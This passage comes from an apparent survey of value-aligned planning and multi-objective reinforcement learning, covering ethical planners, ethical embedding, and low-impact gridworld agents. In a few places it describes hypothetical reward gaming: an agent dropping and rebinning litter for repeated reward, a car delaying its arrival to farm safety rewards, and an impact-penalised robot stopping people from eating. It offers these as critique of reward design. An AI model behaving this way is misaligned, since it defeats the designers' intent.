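Finding the best plan is much harder. Deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a given plan is *non-dominated*, meaning that no other plan up to a certain length is better. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. Even with the hospital robot's four actions, counting waiting, there are 4²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps, which is more than a trillion.

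Classical planning without values is also PSPACE-complete, so adding values doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class. A good planner can also skip most of the candidate plans. But a robot may have to act on a plan without knowing whether a better one exists, and Grandi and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that guarantee a plan close to the best. They had not yet tried the method on a robot, even in simulation.

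Other agents make the choice even harder. Suppose several agents could empty a bin. Whatever one agent does, in the best case someone empties the bin, so an agent that compares best cases has no reason to act. Comparing worst cases fails for the childcare robot, since the children can spoil any plan by moving the toys. The 2023 paper adds *blameworthiness* to deal with such ties. An agent that leaves the bin alone could be to blame if it stays full, because the agent could have emptied it.

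### Choosing dinner from a library of plans

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent avoids most of the search. It keeps track of what it believes, wants and has committed to doing, and picks from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. This is quicker, but the library may not contain the best plan.

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You* (2017), use values to make this choice. Their agent is a companion robot that chooses a meal for an older person. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing serves the value. The programmer labels plans with their effects on these levels. For a goal g, the agent chooses the plan that minimises

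Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²,

where S(v) is the level after the plan's effects and sal(v, g) is how much the value matters for that goal. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones. A value that is already above its target adds nothing to the sum, so serving it further doesn't help.

The four possible meals are pizza from a local shop, pizza from a cheaper but less sustainable multinational, a frozen meal, and toast. The robot walks to the local shop in good weather and drives in bad weather, so the effects of local pizza are averages over both kinds of weather.

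| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Shortfall, levels as printed | Shortfall, levels reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 | **5,951** |
| Multinational pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 | 7,250 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | **6,554** | 6,225 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 | 7,425 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that local pizza wins when every target is 100, all four values matter equally, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. But by their own rule, the frozen meal wins and local pizza comes third. The frozen meal's squared shortfalls sum to 0 + 40² + 27² + 65² = 6,554. Desire is already above its target, so pizza's main attraction doesn't improve its score. Local pizza does win if the same four numbers are assigned to different values,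 for example 20 for desire, 80 for health, 110 for wealth and 50 for sustainability, so the numbers may have been printed in the wrong order.

The two columns also show that the method can usefully adapt to past meals. The same person, with the same targets, gets a frozen meal after several treats but pizza after a long time without one. This fits Schwartz's observation that people pursue competing values at different times. The hospital robot uses a fixed ranking, with no comparable record of which values it has recently neglected.

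But the programmer chooses the numbers, and the paper gives no basis for deciding how many points of health to deduct for a pizza. The test was also small. The solver found the best meal in about a quarter of a second, and Cranefield and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

### Harm as a means or a side effect

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, judge a single plan by a moral principle instead of ranking plans by values. The modeller gives every action and fact a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. Lindner and colleagues test six principles on two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one person. In the second, pushing a big man off a footbridge stops the trolley but kills him.

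| Principle | What it requires of a plan | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action is bad in itself | Allowed | Forbidden | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | Allowed | Allowed | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping parts of the plan would not avoid any harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
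| Asimov's principle | No other plan would avoid any of the harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Allowed | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Good aims, no bad actions, no instrumental harm, more good than bad overall | Allowed | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |

The deontological verdict follows directly from the values the modeller assigned, −1 for pushing and 0 for pulling. To test for instrumental harm, the program must work out whether a death is a means to the goal, which it does by deleting the death from the plan's effects and running the plan again. Without the death on the side track, the five people still live, so that death is a side effect. If the big man stays on the bridge, the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means.

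This result depends on how the modeller described the push. The model uses a single fact, "dead on the track", for both the man's death and his position. If these were separate facts, the program could delete the death and leave the man alive on the track, where he would still stop the trolley. His death would then count as a side effect, and the principle would allow the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it applies to planners too.

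The checks are hard because several actions may cause a harm together. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, deleting the light from only one leaves the room lit, so the program has to consider deleting it from both. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets of actions that the program could skip.

### Planners that use language models

In all of these systems, a person has to write the formulas, effects or moral numbers by hand. Two recent systems give part of this work to a language model. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which the user supplies a planning problem and general principles, such as beneficence or privacy, and the model drafts rules for that situation. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, another program converts the code into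 action costs, and a classical planner uses these costs to find a plan. The user sees this plan next to the one the planner would have made without the rules.

In an earlier test of the underlying method, the model generated code successfully 82.2% of the time, so the user needs to check the code. But Zhong and colleagues admit that the intended users are unlikely to know the planning language. The costs also bring back the problem that Grandi and colleagues wanted to avoid. Because costs add up, many minor breaches can outweigh a serious one unless the serious breach's cost is far enough above theirs.

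In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to decide what a household agent should do when nobody has given it a task. The model weighs seven values and proposes subgoals, a second step criticises the proposal, and a classical planner works out the actions. If the planner proves that a subgoal is impossible, the agent prompts the model to revise it. In a simulated home, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent managed competing values over long sequences of actions in ways that agents driven by instructions or bodily needs did not.

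They adapted the seven values from Schwartz's ten. For example, they dropped universalism because they saw no natural place for it in the daily life of a single agent at home. That is debatable, since universalism includes care for nature and a home uses energy and water. The agent's score is a weighted sum of the gains at each step, but the gain from a step can depend on what happened before it, so cleaning a table that is already clean earns little.

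### What a sum of step rewards can't express without memory

This dependence on the past is the main difference between a formula over a sequence and an ordinary sum of rewards. Suppose the hospital robot promises a nurse that it will stay out of a corridor. "Never break a promise once made" becomes "always, if the robot promises, then it is outside the corridor from that step on". The formula is false for any sequence in which the robot makes the promise and later enters the corridor.

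Suppose a designer tries to express the same value with a reward for each step, in a Markov decision process whose state records only the robot's position. The robot first either promises or waits, then either enters the corridor or stays out. The reward for entering must be the same whether or not the robot promised, because the state and the action are the same. A reward low enough to keep the robot out after a promise therefore also keeps it out when it has made no promise. Changing the reward for promising doesn't help, because the robot has already collected it when it reaches the corridor.

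The designer can solve this by adding memory to the state. If the state includes the fact "has promised", the designer can penalise entering only when that fact is true. More generally, a program can turn an LTLf formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of memory states that tracks the sequence step by step. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives a small example of an automaton that records whether one event happened before another. Once the automaton's memory is part of the state, step rewards can express the value. However, the added memory makes the problem larger, and ten separate promises, with one yes-or-no fact each, can multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

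Some designers add this memory by hand. Lindner and colleagues judge outcomes by the final state, so a plan that injures someone and then heals them can pass. To prevent this, they suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true. The hospital robot already has such facts. Once "annoyed" or "dangerous" is true, no action makes it false again, so the last state is enough to judge all three plans and the temporal operators aren't needed. The childcare robot's rule against taking toys does need them, since the final distribution of toys doesn't show who took what.

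### Degrees and chances

However, formulas lose information that numbers keep. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that people satisfy by degree. For example, "delayed" is true whether the delay lasts ten seconds or an hour. A designer could add separate formulas for delays of more than one minute, five minutes and so on, but would then have a longer list to rank. The system also doesn't count repeated violations. Once the robot has sounded its horn, "never annoying" is false for the whole plan, and sounding the horn again doesn't change the plan's ranking. An earlier planner by Louise Dennis and colleagues can track repeated violations, as Grandi and colleagues point out, but it only covers values that a single action can violate.

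Chance is a bigger problem. In the hospital model, people always move when the robot asks them to. If they sometimes ignored it, the same plan could produce different sequences of states, and "eventually at the destination" might be true of some and false of others. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) studies tiers of temporal goals when actions have several possible outcomes. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) studies preferences among formulas when outcomes depend on chance and other players.

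When outcomes are uncertain, a plan satisfies each value only with some probability. A strict ranking of values then has the same drawback as in Hal's case, because a one-in-a-million difference in the chance of danger would outweigh any difference in the chance that the blood arrives.

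## A litter game and a self-driving car: turning values into rewards with a guarantee

Reinforcement learning deals with chance by comparing average returns, so a designer can reward an agent for serving a value without knowing how each run will turn out. The hard part is deciding how large the reward should be, because if it is too small, the agent gets a higher total reward by ignoring the value. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, calculate the size and prove that an agent that maximises the resulting total will behave ethically, by their definition.

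Their example is the public civility game, in which two agents cross a small grid, say from home to work. The agent on the left, the one that learns, finds litter blocking its path. It can throw the litter aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if the litter lands on it, or take it to a bin, which is safe but slower. The other agent walks a fixed route, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

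### Civility as a norm and a score

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a value as a set of norms and a scoring function. Each norm forbids, permits or requires an action. The function scores actions from −1, for those that go strongly against the value, to 1, for those that strongly promote it. They include the scores because some good actions, such as giving to charity, go beyond duty, so a list of duties and prohibitions would leave them out.

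Civility has one norm in this game, which forbids hitting the other agent with litter. Hitting scores −1 and using the bin scores 1. The *ethical reward* for a step is the sum of two parts:

- a penalty of −1 for each norm the agent breaks
- the action's score if it is positive, and 0 otherwise

An agent can break a norm by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory when it had the chance. Because the second part of the reward is never negative, an action that is blameworthy but permitted brings no penalty. For example, an agent that throws litter onto an empty pavement loses only the reward it would have earned for using the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues made this choice to avoid restricting the agent further.

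The agent also has an *individual reward* of 20 for being at its destination and −1 for every other step, so the game is a MOMDP with two components. A policy is *ethical* if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest individual return among the ethical policies. In the game, an agent with an ethical-optimal policy takes the litter to the bin and otherwise heads to its destination as fast as it can.

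Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write the ethical reward by hand because an agent that learned it from people's behaviour might pick up unethical habits. They are thinking of norms that an agent must always obey. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it.

### Solving for the weight

The agent will learn from a single reward, which is the individual reward plus the ethical reward times a weight *w*. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the search for a suitable weight *ethical embedding*, and their algorithm does it in three steps:

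1. Compute the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight.
2. Pick out the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical returns.
3. Find the weight at which these two have the same total, and use any weight above it.

For the first step, they use *convex hull value iteration*, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return found so far from that state. In each of its repeated updates, it adds each action's reward to the discounted average of the numbers for the possible next states, then keeps the highest result. Convex hull value iteration instead stores a set of return vectors for each state. It updates them in the same way, but discards a vector only if no weights would make it the best.

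In the civility game, three policies remain at the end.

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the litter regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below about 5.2 |
| Norm-abiding: never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The limits in the last column come from setting the totals of neighbouring policies equal:

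- Unethical and norm-abiding: 4.67 − 0.5*w* = 1.43 + 0.12*w*, so *w* = 3.24 / 0.62 ≈ 5.2
- Norm-abiding and ethical: 1.43 + 0.12*w* = 0.59 + 0.24*w*, so *w* = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

As the weight rises, the best policy moves along the hull in order of ethical return, so the last change is always between the two hull policies with the highest ethical return. The algorithm can therefore ignore the rest, but it needs the hull to find the right runner-up. A designer who compared only the ethical and unethical policies would get a threshold of 4.08 / 0.74 ≈ 5.5, which is too low. At a weight of 6, the agent would obey the norm but sometimes leave the litter on the ground.

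### Why the answer is 7

The weight of 7 depends heavily on the discount factor, so it doesn't mean that civility matters seven times as much as getting to work. The returns fit a discount factor of 0.7, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use for learning. The unethical agent arrives on its fourth move, for a return of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. The ethical agent arrives on its sixth move and uses the bin on its fifth, when the reward of 1 is discounted to 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The norm-abiding returns match an agent that goes to the bin in half the runs and arrives one move sooner in the other half, presumably depending on where the other agent is.

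If we score the same three behaviours without discounting, the individual returns are 17, 15.5 and 15, and the ethical returns are −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Any weight above 4/3 then makes the ethical policy best. The agent's options and the meaning of civility are the same as before. Discounting required a larger weight only because the reward for the trip to the bin comes late, and a discount factor of 0.7 makes late rewards count for little.

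### Training at 7.1

To test the result, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with *Q-learning*, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one.

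The agent learned to use the bin. Its returns settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes, out of 5,000 training iterations. The paper's section on learning misprints the weight as 0.71 and the final ethical return as 2.4 instead of 0.24. Anyone who copied that weight would train an uncivil agent, because the unethical policy would then total about 4.3 and the ethical one about 0.8.

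Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, applied the same process to a conversational agent that conducts surveys. The agent learned to question users respectfully while trying to get as much information as possible.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem guarantees that, for any finite MDP with at least one ethical policy, the algorithm returns a reward whose optimal policies are all ethical-optimal.

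The requirement that an ethical policy exists is stronger than it may seem. Suppose the agent could put two pieces of litter in the bin, but only by hitting someone on the way. Ignoring discounting, its ethical return would be 2 − 1 = 1, against 0 for leaving the litter alone. An agent that maximised this return would hit the person, and a higher ethical weight would only strengthen the incentive. The theorem excludes this case because no policy both obeys the norm and collects the most praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But this case isn't a dilemma, since most people would say to leave the litter. The problem arises from adding penalties and praise together as equals. A designer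 could avoid it by making the norm a constraint on the agent instead of part of its reward.

The requirement also fails if every policy has some chance of breaking a norm, because an ethical policy must have an expected penalty of exactly zero. That may be impossible for a robot that works among people who move unpredictably.

The MDP must be finite because otherwise there may be no weight that is large enough. Suppose a car can exceed a safe speed by any amount *x*, which saves *x* minutes but reduces safety by *x*². With a weight of *w* on safety, the total *x* − *wx*² is highest at *x* = 1/(2*w*). A weight of 7 leaves the car 0.07 over the safe speed and a weight of 1,000 leaves it 0.0005 over, but no weight brings the excess to zero. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that pick one action per state, and choosing among these at random can't improve a weighted sum. Among these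 policies, there is a smallest gap between the highest ethical return and any lower one, so a large enough weight makes that gap outweigh any gain in the other reward.

Finally, the agent has to learn the optimal policy. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy has a total of 2.294 and the norm-abiding one 2.282, so an agent that came within 1% of the best total might still not use the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works because they want to change the agent's original task as little as possible. In a simulation, though, a weight of 14 would increase the ethical policy's lead from 0.012 to 0.84 with no obvious drawback.

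Even with a larger weight, the guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of training. The agent can still hit people while it learns, and it learns to avoid them by being penalised when it does. It therefore has to be trained where these collisions harm no one.

### Several values in strict order

An agent usually has to respect more than one value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the method to ranked values in a workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), and a journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026). Each value has a separate reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The agent's goal also counts as a value, which they call achievement, following Schwartz. In the workshop paper,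 achievement cannot rank first, because the end doesn't justify the means.

An ethical policy is now the one that ranks first when policies are compared lexicographically, so lower-ranked values only break ties on higher-ranked ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic objectives from axioms about preference.

In a finite MDP, a weighted sum can reproduce such an order even though it allows trade-offs between values, because the possible gains and losses are limited. With two values, we take every policy that does worse on the higher value than the top-ranked policy and work out how much it gains on the lower value per unit lost on the higher one. If the higher value's relative weight is above the largest of these ratios, the top-ranked policy scores better than all of them. In the civility game, the norm-abiding policy gains 0.84 and loses 0.12, a ratio of 7, while the unethical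 policy gains 4.08 and loses 0.74, a ratio of about 5.5. The largest ratio is 7, the same answer as before.

For more than two values, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues repeat the argument. They find weights that reproduce the order of the lower-ranked values, use them to combine those values into a single reward, and treat that reward as the lesser of two values, with the top value as the greater. This proves that suitable weights exist for any number of values and any ranking.

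The weights may be huge. If a policy saves four minutes and loses only a millionth of a unit of safety, the weight on safety must exceed four million to rule it out. So, at least where such a trade is available, turning a ranking into weights still gives safety priority, however small the loss of safety is relative to the time saved.

Where no such trade is available, small weights are enough, and they may indicate very little about the ranking. The 2023 paper gives an example with one state and four actions. The table lists the values from highest to lowest priority, and the last column is an addition.

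| Action | 1st value | 2nd value | 3rd value | Weights 100, 10, 1 | Weights 4, 3, 1 | Weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | **843** | **47** | **15** |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 15 | 8 |

The lexicographic order is A, B, C, D. All three sets of weights put A first, which is all the theorem requires. But equal weights put B last. If A became unavailable, an agent with equal weights would choose C, although B is much better on the value that is supposed to matter most.

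### A car that avoids pedestrians and bumps

The main example in both papers is an autonomous car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement. In the 2023 version, the car drives across a grid at a speed of zero, one or two cells per step. It receives a reward of 14 for reaching its destination and loses 1 at every other step. It also loses 10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 in comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Two pedestrians walk around the grid and choose at random which crosswalk to use.

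Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. The hull contains 14 policies, and the best one under this ranking returns 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. It reaches the destination without hitting anyone or crossing a bump. The policy that considers only achievement gets 10 for it, but loses 20 on one of the other values and 7.5 on the other. The paper is inconsistent about which loss belongs to which value, but the 20 is probably comfort. Bumps don't move, so a route crosses a whole number of them, and a loss of 20 fits two bumps. A loss of 7.5 fits an average of 0.75 collisions with pedestrians who move at random.

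Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find the weights with *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best values of several unknowns subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the weights, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1. For each of the other 13 policies, a constraint requires the ethical policy's total to be higher by a small margin. Among the weights that satisfy all the constraints, the method selects those that give the ethical policy the lowest total, because they assume that rewards cost the designer something.

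They report weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. A Q-learning agent trained with these weights learned the ethical policy. But safety, the value with the highest priority, has the lowest weight. After weighting, the penalty is 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump. If comfort and safety were swapped by mistake here too, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 7.5, which is still only 2 more than for a bump.

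These weights work because this grid has a route that avoids both bumps and pedestrians. If roadworks closed that route and the car had to choose between a bump and a pedestrian, the printed weights would favour hitting the pedestrian. A new shortcut that endangered someone could also become worthwhile if it saved enough moves. The guarantee covers only the environment for which the program computed the weights, so the designer has to recompute them whenever the environment changes.

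Nothing in the program's objective favoured such low weights over others that meet the constraints. The ethical policy's returns for comfort and safety are zero, so its total is 6 whatever their weights are. Weights of 75 and 55 would satisfy the same constraints and tie for the lowest total. They would also make the car much less likely to accept a collision to save a few moves, though the penalty for hitting a pedestrian would still be smaller than the penalty for a bump.

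### How the ranking changes the drive

The 2026 article reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the ranking of the values. The rules of the 2023 version show why. Four of the rankings don't put achievement first.

| Ranking, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Safety, comfort, achievement | Takes the fastest route that avoids pedestrians and bumps |
| Comfort, safety, achievement | The same |
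| Safety, achievement, comfort | Takes the fastest route that avoids pedestrians, over bumps if that saves time |
| Comfort, achievement, safety | Takes the fastest route that avoids bumps, even if it hits pedestrians |

Swapping safety and comfort at the top makes no difference, because one policy is perfect on both. The position of achievement does matter. In the last row, achievement ranks above safety, so the car considers safety only when two smooth routes are equally fast. This ranking satisfies the rule that achievement may not come first, so the rule isn't enough to keep the agent's own goal from overriding the value that most needs protection.

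Unlike the civility theorem, the theorem for ranked values doesn't require that a policy exists that never does wrong. It covers more cases because a finite MDP always has a top-ranked policy, but "ethical" now means only the best available under the ranking. If every policy puts someone at risk, the ethical one does too. A car that ranks safety first will never set off if every route has a small risk and standing still has none.

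### The cost of adding values

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the method in WalkRoom, an artificial environment with one dimension for each value. Every move along a dimension incurs a penalty on that value, and the agent looks for the goal that requires the least movement along the dimensions with the highest priority. The table gives their times for a grid seven cells long in each dimension. The numbers of states and the times per state are calculated from their figures.

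| Values | States | Time to compute the hull | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 milliseconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 2.9 milliseconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 5.9 milliseconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 21 milliseconds |

With more than seven values, almost every grid took over ten hours. These times overstate how much adding a value slows the computation, because in WalkRoom each added value also multiplies the number of states by seven. A designer who gave the car a fourth value, such as fuel economy, might not need to add any states. The time per state is a fairer measure, and it grew about ninefold between four values and seven.

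Computing the hull took nearly all of this time. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second in total, even with seven values. Since the hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking, a designer who has computed it once can find the policy and weights for a new ranking almost immediately.

An agent can also learn from the ranking itself, without weights. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that do this and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. But an agent that receives the rewards separately could combine them in some other way. For this reason, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Safety embedding*, prefer a single reward, so that the designer keeps control of the priorities.

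In work in progress, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use lexicographic learning to find the weights with less computation. They train one agent with an algorithm that raises the weight on safety whenever safety gets worse during training, then build the single reward from the weights at the last training step. This avoids computing a hull, so it can handle problems as large as a simulated car with continuous steering and acceleration. However, the proof no longer applies, because a car that can steer by any amount has infinitely many policies, and the last weights from one training run may be too small. They also plan to test whether weights from one road work on another, though they don't expect this to be guaranteed. The reversed penalties for bumps and pedestrians in the grid example are a reason for caution.

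Researchers have also adapted ethical embedding to several agents that learn at once. Each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do, so the designer looks for an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. According to Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, an approximate version of this method searches for the weight by retraining the agents for each candidate value. This search accounted for about 86% of the computation in the original experiments.

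### When the written reward is wrong

All of these methods start from rewards that someone has written, and the proofs take those rewards as given. Badly written rewards are a familiar problem in driving, where designers often combine safety, efficiency and comfort in one reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a driving study with the same title as the paper on axioms, describes these combined rewards as hard to tune and highly dependent on context. It cites cases where a poor balance led to driving that put comfort or efficiency ahead of safety.

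Ethical embedding can correct the balance between rewards, but not a mistake in one of them. Suppose the agent in the civility game could drop litter as well as pick it up. It could then drop litter and bin it repeatedly, earning the reward each time. This would count as ethical, because an ethical policy is one that collects the most praise. The problem doesn't arise in the current game, which has only one piece of litter. A designer who expected more litter could penalise the agent for litter left on the ground instead of rewarding it for each trip to the bin.

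The simulated car of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues seems to have a similar problem. Its safety reward gives up to 0.125 per step for staying in the centre of a lane and up to 0.5 for driving in the rightmost lane. It deducts up to 0.7 per step for driving below 20 km/h, and 2,000 for a collision or for leaving the road. Each rule is sensible, but the car keeps receiving the positive rewards while it is on the road and presumably stops receiving them when it arrives. A car that put this reward strictly first would therefore do best to stay in the right lane at just over 20 km/h and delay its arrival as long as possible. Raising the weight on safety would make this worse. The designer would have to change the reward itself, for example by giving zero for good driving and deducting points only for lapses.

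## Gridworld agents that limit side effects: combining objectives without fixed weights

Ethical embedding only protects what someone thought to put in a reward. A designer may penalise a delivery robot for hitting people and forget about vases, open doors and spilled water. A *low-impact agent* also has a general objective to avoid lasting changes to its surroundings that the task doesn't require. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to treat limiting side effects explicitly as a problem with several objectives, and it combined the task and impact objectives with a threshold instead of a weighted sum.

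### Doors, boxes and bottles

The method gives each state a *potential*. In the simplest case, this is 0 if nothing has changed since the start and −1 if something has. The impact reward for a step is the change in potential, so the agent gets −1 for opening a door and +1 for closing it again. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so only lasting changes reduce the agent's total reward. The agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing a door, whereas an agent rewarded for each trip to the bin could gain reward by dropping litter and then binning it.

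The test environments are four small gridworlds. The agent receives the task reward and the impact reward, but a hidden score measures its performance. This score adds a penalty for damage that the task reward leaves out.

| Gridworld | Task reward | Tempting shortcut | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 50 at the goal, −1 per step | Go through the doors and leave them open | 10 for leaving a door open |
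| Sokoban | 50 at the goal, −1 per step | Push a box into a corner, where it stays for good | 25 per wall the box touches at the end |
| Breakable bottles | 25 per bottle delivered, −1 per step | Carry two bottles at once and risk dropping one | 50 per bottle left on the ground |
| Unbreakable bottles | The same | The same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle | The same |

In the doors game, the agent can reach the goal in 6 moves if it leaves the doors open, 8 if it closes them behind it, or 10 if it walks around. The task rewards are 44, 42 and 40, so an agent that considers only these rewards leaves the doors open. Its hidden score is then at most 34, and closing the doors would have been best.

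### A threshold on impact

Vamplew and colleagues tried several rules that use *thresholded lexicographic ordering*. In the main version, the agent estimates two returns for each action, one for impact and one for the task. It caps the impact return at a threshold and picks the action with the highest capped return. Actions that reach the threshold tie, and among these the agent picks the one with the highest task return. Unlike an agent with a strict lexicographic order, this one ignores further differences in impact once impact is acceptable.

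Agents with this rule ended up with the best policy in all four gridworlds, but some stalled for long periods during training in the game with breakable bottles. An agent that has picked up two bottles can't put one down, and it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the source and the destination. If that risk puts every useful move below the threshold, the rule makes the agent prefer to stand still.

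Thresholds also make errors more serious. Vamplew and colleagues report a previously unknown problem with rules of this kind when the agent's estimates are noisy. A small error in an estimate changes a weighted sum only slightly, but near a threshold it can make a safe action fail the threshold or a harmful one pass it.

Deciding what counts as impact is a harder problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that penalties for side effects can give an agent an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other agents make. For example, a household robot with such a penalty might stop people from eating their dinner. They trace this incentive to the choice of baseline state and the way deviation from it is measured. The gridworlds use the starting state as the baseline, which works there because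 only the agent changes anything.

### Soft maximin

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert point out that research on low-impact agents has typically used weighted sums. They also want a range of objectives to constrain one another, instead of having safety constrain a single task. Their approach is a softer version of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. It passes each objective's return *x* through a curve and adds up the results:

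- *f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0
- *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) if *x* is 0 or below

The curve is steep for losses and flatter for gains. A small improvement counts about 20 times as much at −3 as at 0, and a quarter as much at 3. An objective that is doing badly therefore gets priority, like a neglected value in the robot that chooses dinner. Unlike a threshold, the curve always gives the agent some reason to make progress on the task.

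In the breakable-bottles game, this agent made fewer mistakes while learning than the thresholded one and ended up performing equally well, but it did worse in Sokoban. To test whether smoothness explained the faster learning, Smith and colleagues rounded the returns to increasingly coarse steps before applying the curve, and performance in the breakable-bottles game fell.

They also multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they rescaled the impact reward, soft maximin beat the threshold method in 5 of 16 comparisons and lost in 2. Soft maximin still depends on the units of measurement, perhaps more than a weighted sum does, because with an exponential, changing the units also changes how strongly the agent avoids losses. The curve suits returns between about −3 and 3.

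Another of their rules squares the impact return and negates the result. It did worse than a plain sum because it is designed for impact rewards that are never positive. Under the potential method, closing a door earns 1, which this rule turns into −1, so the agent is penalised for repairing the damage as if it had caused more.

In the last tests, which have no end point, an agent must balance food and drink. A step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. A step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The sum of the two supplies rises by 0.01 per step on the food tile and by 0.002 per step on the drink tile, so an agent that maximises the sum does best to stay on the food tile, even though its drink supply keeps falling. An agent can keep both supplies growing by spending about five steps on drink for every step on food. Agents using soft maximin found such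 a compromise, as did agents using an older rule that applies −e^(−*x*) to gains as well as losses.

The two rules differed once the researchers added gold. When gold was worth 1.6 per step, the soft maximin agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, with a small loss of food and drink, while the agent with the older rule spent 40. The older rule's curve flattens so quickly that its agent hardly benefits from large gains, and beyond a certain point that agent collected gold less often as gold became more valuable.

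### The compromise that no weights can reach

Suppose an agent serves two values and has three policies, with returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle policy is on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum selects it. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the other two policies score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), so one of them always scores at least 5, while the middle policy always scores 4. A rule that requires a return of at least 3 on each value selects the middle policy.

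The agent could also flip a coin at the start of each run and follow one of the extreme policies. Its average return is then (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both values, although every single run neglects one value completely. Whether the coin flip is better depends on when we apply the rule that combines the values, which researchers call the *utility function* *u*. If **G** is the vector of returns from one run and E is the average over runs, there are two criteria:

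- *Scalarised expected return*, *u*(E[**G**]), averages the runs first and then applies the utility function to the average.
- *Expected scalarised return*, E[*u*(**G**)], applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results.

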